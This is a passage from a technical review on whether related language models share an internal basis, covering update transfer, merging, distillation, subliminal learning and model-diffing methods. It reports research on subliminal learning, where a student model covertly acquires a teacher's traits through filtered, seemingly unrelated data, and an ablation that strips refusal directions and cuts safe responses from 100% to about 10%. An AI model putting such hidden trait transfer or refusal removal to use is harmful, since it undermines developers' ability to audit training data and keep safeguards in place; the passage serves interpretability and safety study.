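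Cao and colleagues found the same in models with 70 billion weights. The update from Llama 3 raised Llama 3.1's score on MATH from 16.2 to 49.8, nearly matching Llama 3 Instruct's 50.0 but well below Llama 3.1 Instruct's 66.2. Tool use, which models normally learn only in post-training, also transferred, with the score on the API-Bank test rising from 13.3 to 82.9.

More specialised updates can also transfer. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct, accuracy on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, matching the fine-tuned 3.0 model. Accuracy in Malagasy also rose, from 27.6% to 32.3%. Accuracy in Sinhala did not improve, but Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better in that language than the fine-tuned 3.0 model.

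As with merging, a small rotation could go unnoticed. If the residual stream had rotated by φ between versions, the useful part of an update to a matrix that reads from the stream would shrink to cos φ times its original size. A rotation of 60 degrees would halve it, but one of 10 degrees would reduce it by only 1.5%.

### Near and distant checkpoints

The history of OLMo 2 7B is public, while that of the Llama models is uncertain. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from OLMo's pretraining. Three come from 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps into the main stage, and two from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a much shorter second stage with better data and more mathematics. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics problems and added each resulting update to the other four checkpoints. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

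| Update added | Main stage, 300,000 steps | Main stage, 600,000 | Main stage, 929,000 | Second stage, 6,000 | Second stage, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From main stage, 300,000 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From main stage, 600,000 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From main stage, 929,000 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From second stage, 6,000 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
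| From second stage, 12,000 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Direct fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Fine-tuning updates transfer best between close checkpoints. Between the two second-stage checkpoints, a transferred update does about as well as direct fine-tuning. Within the main stage, it gives at best less than half of the gain from direct fine-tuning. Updates from the first two checkpoints sharply lower the scores of the second-stage models, with the final model falling from 65.5% to below 20%.

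The first two checkpoints are more than a trillion tokens apart, at about 4 million tokens per step. The update from one still helps the other, so some correspondence between their weights evidently survives that much pretraining.

Interference is a more likely explanation for the failures than a gradual loss of the shared basis. The update from step 600,000 helps the checkpoint 329,000 steps later, at step 929,000, but severely damages the final checkpoint, only 12,000 steps after that. If basis loss were the cause, the second stage would have had to disturb the basis more than all those earlier steps did. But the second stage had already taught the model much of the same mathematics, so an update designed to teach it to a weaker model may disrupt what the model has learned. Further fine-tuning also repaired the damage, raising the final checkpoint with the update from step 600,000 from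 17.3% to 78.7%.

The second-stage updates fail on the earlier checkpoints for a simpler reason. Fine-tuning added only about 10 points to models that already scored around 65%, so these updates contain little of the skill the weaker models lack.

Lin and colleagues conclude that updates transfer best between linearly connected checkpoints. But they infer the connection from the transfer scores, so the grid cannot be evidence that a missing connection caused the failures.

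### Merging a model with its own starting point

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and much larger case. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson models by continuing the pretraining of two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, on up to 200 billion tokens of legal, news and general text. This taught the models the new material but damaged skills from their earlier post-training. The developers therefore averaged the continued model's weights with those of its starting point, without any alignment, and then post-trained the result.

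The experiments covered learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.00002, 20 to 200 billion training tokens, and many mixing ratios. The best results came from strong continued pretraining followed by a merge that stayed close to the starting point. These merged models did better on both legal and general tasks than models trained more gently, and the merge restored most of the lost general ability.

If training had reordered many neurons, averaging should have damaged the general skills further instead of restoring them. This evidence is limited because a merge that keeps most of the original weights tolerates a larger mismatch than an equal average does, and because post-training could have repaired some of the damage before the comparison. The 200 billion tokens are also less than 4% of what Coder received.

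### Tokens, learning rate, data and vocabulary

Chen and colleagues estimate how far continued pretraining moves the weights by multiplying the learning rate by the number of tokens. This makes sense for Adam, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. But steps in different directions partly cancel out, so the product is only a rough estimate of displacement, and it doesn't directly measure basis mismatch.

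The number of training tokens alone is a poor predictor of how similar a model stays to its base. Coder 1.5B trained on about five times as many tokens as Math 1.5B but has a higher cosine similarity with its base, 0.704 compared with 0.526. A difference in learning rate or data could explain this. Hui and colleagues trained Coder on 70% code, 20% general text and 10% mathematics, with the general text taken from Qwen2.5's own pretraining corpus. Training on familiar text favors weights that preserve the model's existing computations. About a third of Thomson's training text was likewise general material meant to preserve existing skills.

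The RoBERTa experiments also suggest that compatibility depends on the training data. The last of the four continued models had trained the longest, yet it worked best with updates from the original RoBERTa. Performance also dropped less along the line between it and the original model than along the line for the model trained on Amazon reviews two stages earlier. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because the last stage used news, which resembles RoBERTa's original training data. Compatibility can evidently recover with further training, which would be hard to explain if each stage had shuffled more neurons.

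A new vocabulary causes a different problem. If two models divide text into different tokens, the rows of their embedding matrices no longer correspond, so one cannot simply subtract or average them. Cao and colleagues therefore require both models to use the same tokenizer. The other layers can still keep their basis, as they did when Zhang and Goldstein gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new tokenizer. Coder avoids most of this problem because it keeps Qwen2.5's vocabulary and adds only a few special tokens.

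Extending the context length can also affect attention. Late in Coder's training, Hui and colleagues raised the base frequency of the rotary position embeddings from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which slows most of their rotations. The queries and keys have to adapt to the new speeds, so attention patterns may change. But the same pairs of dimensions are still rotated together, and the change creates no pressure for MLP neurons to swap positions.

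## Does a distilled student share its teacher's basis?

A student shares its teacher's basis only if its starting weights came from the teacher or from a checkpoint that both descend from. Training on the teacher's outputs can't put the student's neurons in the teacher's order, because the outputs don't depend on that order. If someone shuffles the teacher's hidden neurons before distillation, an exact repeat of the student's training ends in the same weights, which can't match the neuron order of both versions of the teacher. For the same reason, Zhu and colleagues count a student with its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher.

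This argument assumes the student trains only on the teacher's outputs. Some distillation methods also train the student to match the teacher's hidden activations, which depend on the teacher's basis.

### Teacher and student from one checkpoint

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. This teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original checkpoint on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose to 59.8%, although they had filtered out any text about spelling or counting letters.

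Such a teacher and student are two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, so they should share its basis. Here, both training runs used LoRA on the attention weights only, so every MLP neuron in both models still has the checkpoint's weights, and the neurons are certain to match. The frozen MLPs and embeddings also still read from and write to the residual stream in the checkpoint's coordinates.

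### A student built on another model's checkpoint

DeepSeek's R1-Distill models include both Qwen and Llama students, all trained on text from the reasoning model R1. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the documented starting point for the 7B Qwen student and Llama-3.1-8B for the 8B Llama student. The residual stream has 3,584 coordinates in the Qwen student, 4,096 in the Llama student and 7,168 in R1, so these two students can't share a basis with R1 or with each other.

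Merging shows that the Qwen students share a basis with their Qwen relatives. Yang and colleagues' interpolation between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was earlier evidence of this. Other researchers merge the same pair to get a model that reasons well but writes shorter answers. The table gives accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, as reported in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

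| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Merged by task arithmetic | Merged by TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.9 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
| MATH500 | 52.2 | 87.4 | 83.4 | 81.8 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 36.4 | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Olympiad | 17.5 | 51.0 | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| College | 22.6 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Average | 32.8 | 54.5 | 53.5 | 54.8 |

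Both merged models beat both originals on three of the benchmarks, so their scores don't come only from staying close to the distilled model. According to the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025), merging models that reason at length with models that answer briefly can shorten responses by up to 55% without loss of quality.

Merging works less well at other sizes. For the 1.5B models, *QA-Merging* (2026) reports an average of 36.0 after task arithmetic, compared with 44.3 for the distilled model and 23.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The merged score is slightly above the midpoint of the two, whereas averaging models with unrelated bases usually ruins both. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that merged 14B and 32B models have trouble combining accuracy with short answers. This looks like a conflict between two styles of answering, not a basis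 mismatch. *MI-Distillation* (2026) interpolated between R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which both descend from Qwen2.5-14B, and found that changing the mixing ratio traded correctness against depth of reasoning.

### A student cut out of its teacher

Meta made Llama 3.2 3B and 1B by pruning (removing parts of) Llama 3.1 8B and then training what was left, partly on the outputs of larger Llama models. Zhu and colleagues worked out which layers the small models had inherited.

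The test that Zhu and colleagues ran on the 21 Llama-7B models requires two models of the same width, so they used a different test here. They ran the same text through both models and matched the MLP neurons of a block in one model to those of a block in the other. They did this twice, once using the outputs of the gate matrix G and once using those of the second matrix, U. The two matchings should pair the same neurons if one block descends from the other, and should agree only by chance if the blocks are unrelated. The test doesn't depend on how either model numbers its neurons.

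Of the 896 pairs of blocks from the 8B and 3B models, those with a value below 0.0001 counted as matches. The values behave like p-values in practice, so chance should produce about 0.09 matches. All 28 blocks of the 3B model matched a block of the 8B model, in the original order. The 8B blocks without a match are numbers 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta apparently removed every sixth block from the eleventh onwards.

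The test matched 13 of the 1B model's 16 blocks to blocks in the 8B model: the first six, then 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, and finally 31 and 32. The pattern suggests the other three came from blocks 24, 27 and 30, but the test did not detect these matches.

Pruning also narrowed the layers, cutting each MLP from 14,336 neurons in the 8B model to 8,192 in the 3B model. In the first block, the neurons that Zhu and colleagues matched were spread across the larger MLP's whole index range. If the remaining neurons are evenly spaced and in their original order, neuron 512 of the small model corresponds to roughly neuron 896 of the large one. Comparing the two models index by index would therefore pair unrelated neurons.

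The renumbering is not a symmetry. Leaving aside the narrower residual stream, pruning an MLP changes its matrices as follows:

G → GC, U → UC, D → CᵀD

C has 14,336 rows and 8,192 columns, and each column contains a single 1 that selects a neuron to keep. A permutation matrix P has the same form but is square, so PPᵀ is the identity and the output stays the same. CCᵀ is not the identity because C discards 6,144 neurons, which changes the output. The remaining neurons start with the weights they had in the teacher, and only their indices differ.

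An index map, which lists the teacher neuron each student neuron came from, is therefore enough to compare the MLPs. The developer who pruned the model can save this map, and anyone else can estimate it by matching neurons. The residual stream needs a map too, because it shrank from 4,096 to 3,072 coordinates. One index map works for every layer if Meta only deleted coordinates, but an index map isn't enough if Meta rotated the stream before cutting it. The block test can't distinguish these possibilities because it covers only neurons inside the MLPs.

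Removing whole layers is simpler because the remaining ones keep their width. Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation*, removed almost every other layer from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained the resulting student on 2.1 billion tokens. They then put the teacher's layers back, a few at a time, without further training. Performance rose smoothly from the student's level to the teacher's, so the teacher's layers could evidently still use the student's residual stream. The same procedure worked with DistilBERT and its teacher BERT. But the Qwen student's training loss included a term that pulled its hidden activations towards the teacher's, so the result doesn't show how well the basis would survive training on outputs alone.

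Two students cut from related teachers don't need an index map between them if the developers removed the same parts from each teacher. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) cut students in the same way from Qwen3-4B-Base and three post-trained versions of it. They distilled only the base student, then added its weight change to the other students. The resulting models did about as well on mathematics as students that had been distilled separately. Low-loss straight lines also connected the distilled students of the base and post-trained models, as they did the full-size models.

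### A student with random starting weights

A student that starts from random weights has its neurons in an arbitrary order, like any separately trained network. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained such a student as a control, with the same architecture and loss as the student cut from Qwen3-4B-Base. Putting the teacher's layers back barely improved this student. Unrelated coordinates may be part of the reason, but the loss should have drawn the student's residual stream towards the teacher's. After only 2.1 billion tokens of training from random weights, the student may also have been too weak to supply useful activations.

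Models can produce similar outputs without sharing coordinates. Wu and colleagues gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and measured how much the models' 20 most likely next tokens overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pythia models trained on identical data from separate random starts scored 0.48 on average. Three R1-Distill models scored 0.39 with the checkpoints they were fine-tuned from, even though only these pairs share trained weights. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the scores were 0.35 for the Pythia models and 0.33 for the R1-Distill pairs. The Pythia models are not teacher and student, but distillation from outputs also rewards a student only for its predictions. Comparing the internals of models trained from separate random starts requires symmetry alignment or a method that doesn't assume shared coordinates, such as a crosscoder.

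### Subliminal learning

The letter-counting student is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025. In their best-known experiment, a teacher with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them developed the same preference. The preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model but not, for example, when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. Subliminal learning therefore looked like a possible test for shared weights, and perhaps for a shared basis.

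Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason, which Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) restate in *Learning Through Noise*. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small step of training on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The case of squared error shows why. Let τ be the teacher's small weight change, written as a column, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jτ. One gradient step with learning rate η moves the student by ηJᵀJτ, and the dot product of this step with τ is

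τᵀ(ηJᵀJτ) = η‖Jτ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless τ has no effect on these outputs.

The theorem covers a single step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of digits correctly. Its training gradient pointed slightly towards better classification on 78% of steps. Removing that component reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, while the student still learned to match the spare outputs.

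### Transfer without a shared start

Brockers and colleagues found that a small digit classifier could learn from a teacher that shared only some of its starting weights, though *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) later argued that teacher and student must share their starting weights. They gave the student new random hidden layers but kept the teacher's starting output weights. With enough spare outputs, the student still learned to classify digits. The shared output weights probably tie the last hidden layer to the teacher's coordinates, but nothing similar fixes the order of the neurons in the first hidden layer. When Brockers and colleagues also randomised the weights that produce the digit scores, accuracy stayed at chance.

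Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer between separately pretrained language models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026). They fine-tuned teachers to prefer a particular animal, trained students on the teachers' number sequences, and measured how likely the students were to name the animal. They pretrained new models for this because the released Pythia models that were supposed to differ only in their random starting weights turned out to have the same starting weights. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the animal than every control student. The last column gives the median increase in probability among those students, in percentage points.

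| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same random start, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
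| OLMo: different random start, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million weights | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer exceeds chance in every row, so subliminal learning doesn't require a shared starting point or a shared architecture. It is still much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same pretrained model. Sharing a random initialization matters less, and for OLMo it helped less than sharing training data.

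Part of the signal is simple enough for an unrelated model to learn. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with randomly drawn ones, preserving only how often each number occurred. In Pythia, these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer between copies of the same model, but in OLMo they produced only 5% to 36%.

The advantage of a shared model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its text. Transfer then occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. These probabilities can reveal the teacher's favourite animal directly, because the teacher rates words for that animal as more likely. In a related experiment, Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most likely tokens and excluded animal names. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, but almost none occurred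 from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one.

More complex traits may depend more on a shared checkpoint. Dubiński and colleagues also trained Nemotron-3-Nano, a model from a different family, on answers from their letter-counting Qwen teacher. Its accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

Findings also conflict on whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it disappears under full fine-tuning. However, Tang and colleagues observed it under full fine-tuning, and the LessWrong post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports it under full fine-tuning and at every LoRA rank, given a suitable learning rate and enough data.

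Even strong transfer doesn't show that two models have their neurons in the same order. Training commutes with reordering, so if someone shuffled a student's neurons before training, the student would pick up the trait just as well, but its neurons would no longer line up with the teacher's. Only a comparison of the models' weights or activations can show whether their neurons correspond. Strong transfer of a complex skill, with all related tokens filtered out, still suggests that two models share a checkpoint. Weak transfer is little evidence either way, since Tang and colleagues found it both between unrelated models and between copies of the same early checkpoint.

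## What does a shared basis allow in model diffing, and how can it be checked?

When two models share a basis, researchers can compare them coordinate by coordinate without aligning them first. Some diffing methods depend on the shared basis more than others, so a mismatch that ruins one method may not affect another.

### What each method assumes

Subtracting weights requires the closest match between the two models. They must agree on the order of neurons and heads, the bases inside the heads, the scaling, and the orientation of the residual stream, because changing any of these changes the weights.

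Subtracting activations requires less alignment than subtracting weights. In an MLP's hidden layer, the two models' neurons must be in the same order. In the residual stream, only the stream's own directions must match, because the MLP sums its neurons' contributions before adding them to the stream, so neuron order has no effect. Most diffing methods work on the residual stream, so evidence that the neurons match supports these methods only indirectly. They also need a check that the stream's directions have not rotated between the models.

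Many methods use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned feature directions. Its encoder computes the weights, and its decoder computes the sum. Training an SAE on the differences between two models' activations assumes that the models share a basis, as plain subtraction does. Applying one model's SAE to the other model assumes that the features have the same directions in both. A probe, which is a linear classifier trained on activations, uses only one direction, so only that direction needs to match between the models.

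Crosscoders assume the least. In the version that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, a crosscoder reconstructs the activations h of a base model and h′ of a chat model from the same feature strengths fⱼ, but with separate directions:

h(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + b

h′(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) d′ⱼ + b′

If the chat model's activations are the base model's activations rotated by R, then d′ⱼ = dⱼR and b′ = bR fit the chat model as well as dⱼ and b fit the base model. Rotation preserves length, so each feature's direction has the same length in both models, and the crosscoder correctly treats the feature as shared.

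The table shows what each method would find if two models differed only by a 10-degree rotation of the residual stream.

| Method | What must agree | Effect of a 10-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting weights | Every basis and scale in the network | Matrices connected to the stream seem to change by 17% |
| Subtracting stream activations, or training an SAE on the differences | The stream's directions | Every activation seems to change by 17% |
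| Applying one model's SAE or probe to the other | The directions that the SAE or probe uses | Features weaken slightly, and others may switch on |
| Crosscoder | Nothing, if both models process the same inputs | All features are shared, with directions 10 degrees apart |

### A rotation that looks like a change

The 17% follows from simple geometry. Suppose the second model's stream is rotated by an angle t in every plane. Within one plane, the old and new positions of an activation form a triangle with the origin. Two sides have the same length r and meet at the angle t, so the third side is 2r sin(t/2). The planes are perpendicular to each other, so the squared differences add up, and for the whole activation x

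‖xR − x‖ / ‖x‖ = 2 sin(t/2)

The same rotation looks large or small depending on the measure. The last column gives sin² t, the share of the rotated activation's squared length that is perpendicular to its original direction.

| Rotation | Cosine similarity | Apparent change | Share outside the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.9998 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 5° | 0.996 | 8.7% | 0.8% |
| 10° | 0.985 | 17% | 3% |
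| 30° | 0.866 | 52% | 25% |

An SAE trained on the differences would find plenty of features in a pure rotation. If x = Σ fⱼdⱼ, then the difference is

xR − x = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(R − I)

Every feature of the base model therefore reappears in the difference on the same inputs as before, at 17% of its usual strength for a 10-degree rotation. The resulting dictionary could contain interpretable features for Python code or French text that are unrelated to fine-tuning.

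A rotation can also change which features a reused SAE activates. If the SAE uses only one feature at a time and two of its feature directions are 10 degrees apart, a 10-degree rotation can move an activation from the first direction exactly onto the second. The SAE reconstructs both activations perfectly but uses a different feature for each, so the feature strengths have a cosine similarity of 0 even though the activations have a cosine similarity of 0.985. A random rotation in thousands of dimensions is unlikely to move one feature direction exactly onto another, but large dictionaries contain many similar features, so a small change can decide which of them are active.

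*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) argues that fine-tuning naturally drifts along such rotations because they leave the loss unchanged and barely affect the weight decay penalty. But the gradient has no component along them, though Adam's updates might, so the size of the rotation has to be measured.

### Applying one model's dictionary to another

An SAE can reconstruct activations poorly when it is reused on a separately trained model, because the two models don't share a basis. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an SAE on one Pythia model with 70 million weights and applied it to eight others trained with different random seeds. McCann measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean. The average ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 across layers and was negative in the middle and later layers. Fitting one rotation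 for each pair of models at each layer raised the averages to between 0.85 and 0.99.

Reconstruction can be good even when the features don't match. Even after the rotation, the strengths of individual features in two models correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average, depending on the layer. In a much smaller model, McCann found that an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Good reconstruction after the rotation therefore shows mainly that the rotation has lined up the directions in which activations vary most.

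McCann also compared two checkpoints from a single Pythia training run, after 3,000 and 143,000 steps. The SAE's explained variance was 0.907 at the checkpoint it was trained on and −0.86 at the other, which a rotation raised to 0.73. That rotation corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.72, or 44 degrees if every direction turned equally. As with the rotations estimated from embeddings, the true angle is probably smaller, but a model can evidently change basis a lot after the first 2% of pretraining. Developers usually fine-tune finished checkpoints, where the results are much better.

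*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarises an early test of SAEs on base and chat models. Researchers replaced a layer's activations in the Mistral-7B chat model with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's predictive performance survived. The base model's SAE preserved 98.85%, and an SAE trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. But for the first Gemma-2B, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

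*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports the same contrast for more specialised models. An SAE trained on Mistral-7B worked reasonably well on MetaMath, a version fine-tuned on mathematics, and the two models' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.965. An SAE trained on Gemma-2B did much worse on a version fine-tuned on Python code, where the similarity was only 0.669. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Python model was fine-tuned from Gemma's instruct version and so had been through two rounds of fine-tuning.

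Wang found that the instruct version of this Gemma-2B was unusually far from its base model, which suggests that the first round was the bigger problem. A similarity of 0.669 would correspond to a uniform rotation of 48 degrees, but it could equally come from real changes in what the model represents. Fitting a rotation and applying the SAE again, as McCann did, would help distinguish between these explanations.

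### Probes that survive a large rotation

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that use similar words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the model's R1-Distill and instruct versions. The table shows how far the direction from harmless to harmful requests turned, and the probe's AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one.

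| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: angle | Distilled: AUC | Instruct: angle | Instruct: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 33.6° | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 24.2° | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 17.4° | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 17.1° | 0.938 |

The probes worked about as well on the new models, although the direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. If the two classes form round clouds of equal spread, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between them, which is still 82% at 35 degrees. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of it. Some of the turning was probably in directions that don't affect how well a probe separates the classes.

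These angles of 17 to 35 degrees could arise without the basis rotating that far. The weights of Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version have a cosine similarity above 0.999, which limits any uniform rotation to less than 3 degrees, yet the direction between the two classes turned by 24 degrees. Most of that turn must therefore come from a change in how the model represents these requests. For the distilled models, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from properties unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they turned by similar amounts. A rotation of the whole residual stream would have this effect, but so would many small changes to the model's representations.

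A working probe is therefore good evidence that one useful direction survives, but weak evidence that subtraction is safe. If two activations of equal length are 35 degrees apart, their difference is 60% as long as either one.

### Similar activations, different features

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that activations can stay similar while the features in them appear to change a lot. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B Instruct on different tasks, then passed the activations from before and after fine-tuning through an SAE trained on the original model. The table gives cosine similarities after 2,000 training examples.

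| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The two measures conflict less than they seem to. Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.960 still differ by 28% of that length. The similarity can also be high because activations share a large constant component across inputs. Suppose this component is perpendicular to the part that varies from token to token, and five times as long. If fine-tuning replaced the varying part with something unrelated, the cosine similarity would still be 25/26, or 0.96. Tsatsos found a related problem in which a few coordinates with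 very large values made raw cosines vary between 0.63 and 0.99 within the same family of models. Subtracting the mean activation before comparing removes the constant component.

A rotated basis can't explain Chopra's results on its own, because a change of basis has to rotate the residual stream by the same angle at every layer. The similarity of 0.996 at layer 7 limits that angle to about 5 degrees, but the similarity of 0.960 at layer 22 would require 16 degrees. A change that grows with depth is therefore a sign of something other than a uniform rotation.

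Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, studied six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained SAEs on the base models and measured the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained. That share rose by about 5% when they switched from ordinary text to conversations on the same model, and by another 2% to 3% when they switched to the chat model. More of the increase therefore came from the change in text than from fine-tuning.

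Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens whose activations in the two models had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. The SAEs still reconstructed these activations fairly well but used different features. Of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features respond to new inputs, and they call this feature drift.

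Rotation is an unlikely cause here too. The weights of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version are so similar that a uniform rotation between them could be at most about 4 degrees, which would put less than 0.5% of an activation's squared length outside its original direction. A similarity below 0.9 would require at least 26 degrees. But the overlap figures need a baseline, because an SAE that selects the 100 strongest features can switch some of them after any small change. Measuring the overlap after a random change of the same size would provide one.

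Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the drifting features affect behavior. In each version of Gemma-2-2B, they picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then fitted a combination of each list's features as closely as possible to the direction that controls refusal in the chat model. Removing the chat list's approximation lowered the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base list's approximation lowered it only to about 70%. So the base model's dictionary contains useful directions for refusal, but those features may not mean the same thing in both models, because the fitting step would make any sufficiently similar set of directions work.

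### Changes that come from the dictionary

Some researchers retrain the SAE at each checkpoint to follow features through fine-tuning, but retraining moves an SAE's features even when the model stays the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a dataset released with an anonymous paper, measures this effect by retraining the base model's SAE on the unchanged base model, using the same procedure as for the fine-tuned checkpoints. For one type of SAE at layer 18, the reported share of apparent drift due to retraining is 95.1%, or 91.3% after a correction for inactive features, which suggests that retraining alone produced nearly all of it. The repeated runs cover only SAE training, not fine-tuning.

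Training a new SAE from scratch is even less reliable. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a finding that two SAEs trained on identical data with different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. When researchers train separate SAEs on a base model and a chat model, most of the unmatched features may therefore come from SAE training rather than from differences between the models. The paper also argues for comparing any change with the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs, which most studies of how reinforcement learning affects models' internals have not done.

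Refitting an SAE can also hide a real change. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed Pythia and Gemma models through five generations of training on their own output. The original SAEs' reconstructions grew steadily worse, especially in deeper layers, and training the SAEs further repaired most of this loss. But in Pythia, the few best features for recognising a concept still did so less accurately than before, even though the full set of features still contained the information.

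### Artefacts in crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, which removes the need to match two sets of features. It also gives each feature a separate direction in each model, so it still works if one model's activations are rotated relative to the other's. But training it can create false differences between the models. Researchers usually call a feature "chat-only" if its direction has almost no length in the base model. Minder and colleagues found 3,176 such features in a standard crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, and most of them were artefacts.

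The standard crosscoder keeps its features sparse with a penalty proportional to each feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. This causes two problems. The first, complete shrinkage, removes weak features from one model. Suppose a concept is present with strength s in the base model, and the crosscoder gives it a direction of length c there. With a penalty of μ per unit of length, training minimises

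(s − c)² + μc

For a concept with strength s, the best length is c = s − μ/2, or zero if s is below μ/2. With μ = 0.2, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model gets lengths of 0.9 and 0. The concept looks chat-only, although the base model has it too.

The second problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept as two features, one chat-only and one base-only. A single shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2μ to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add μ each, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

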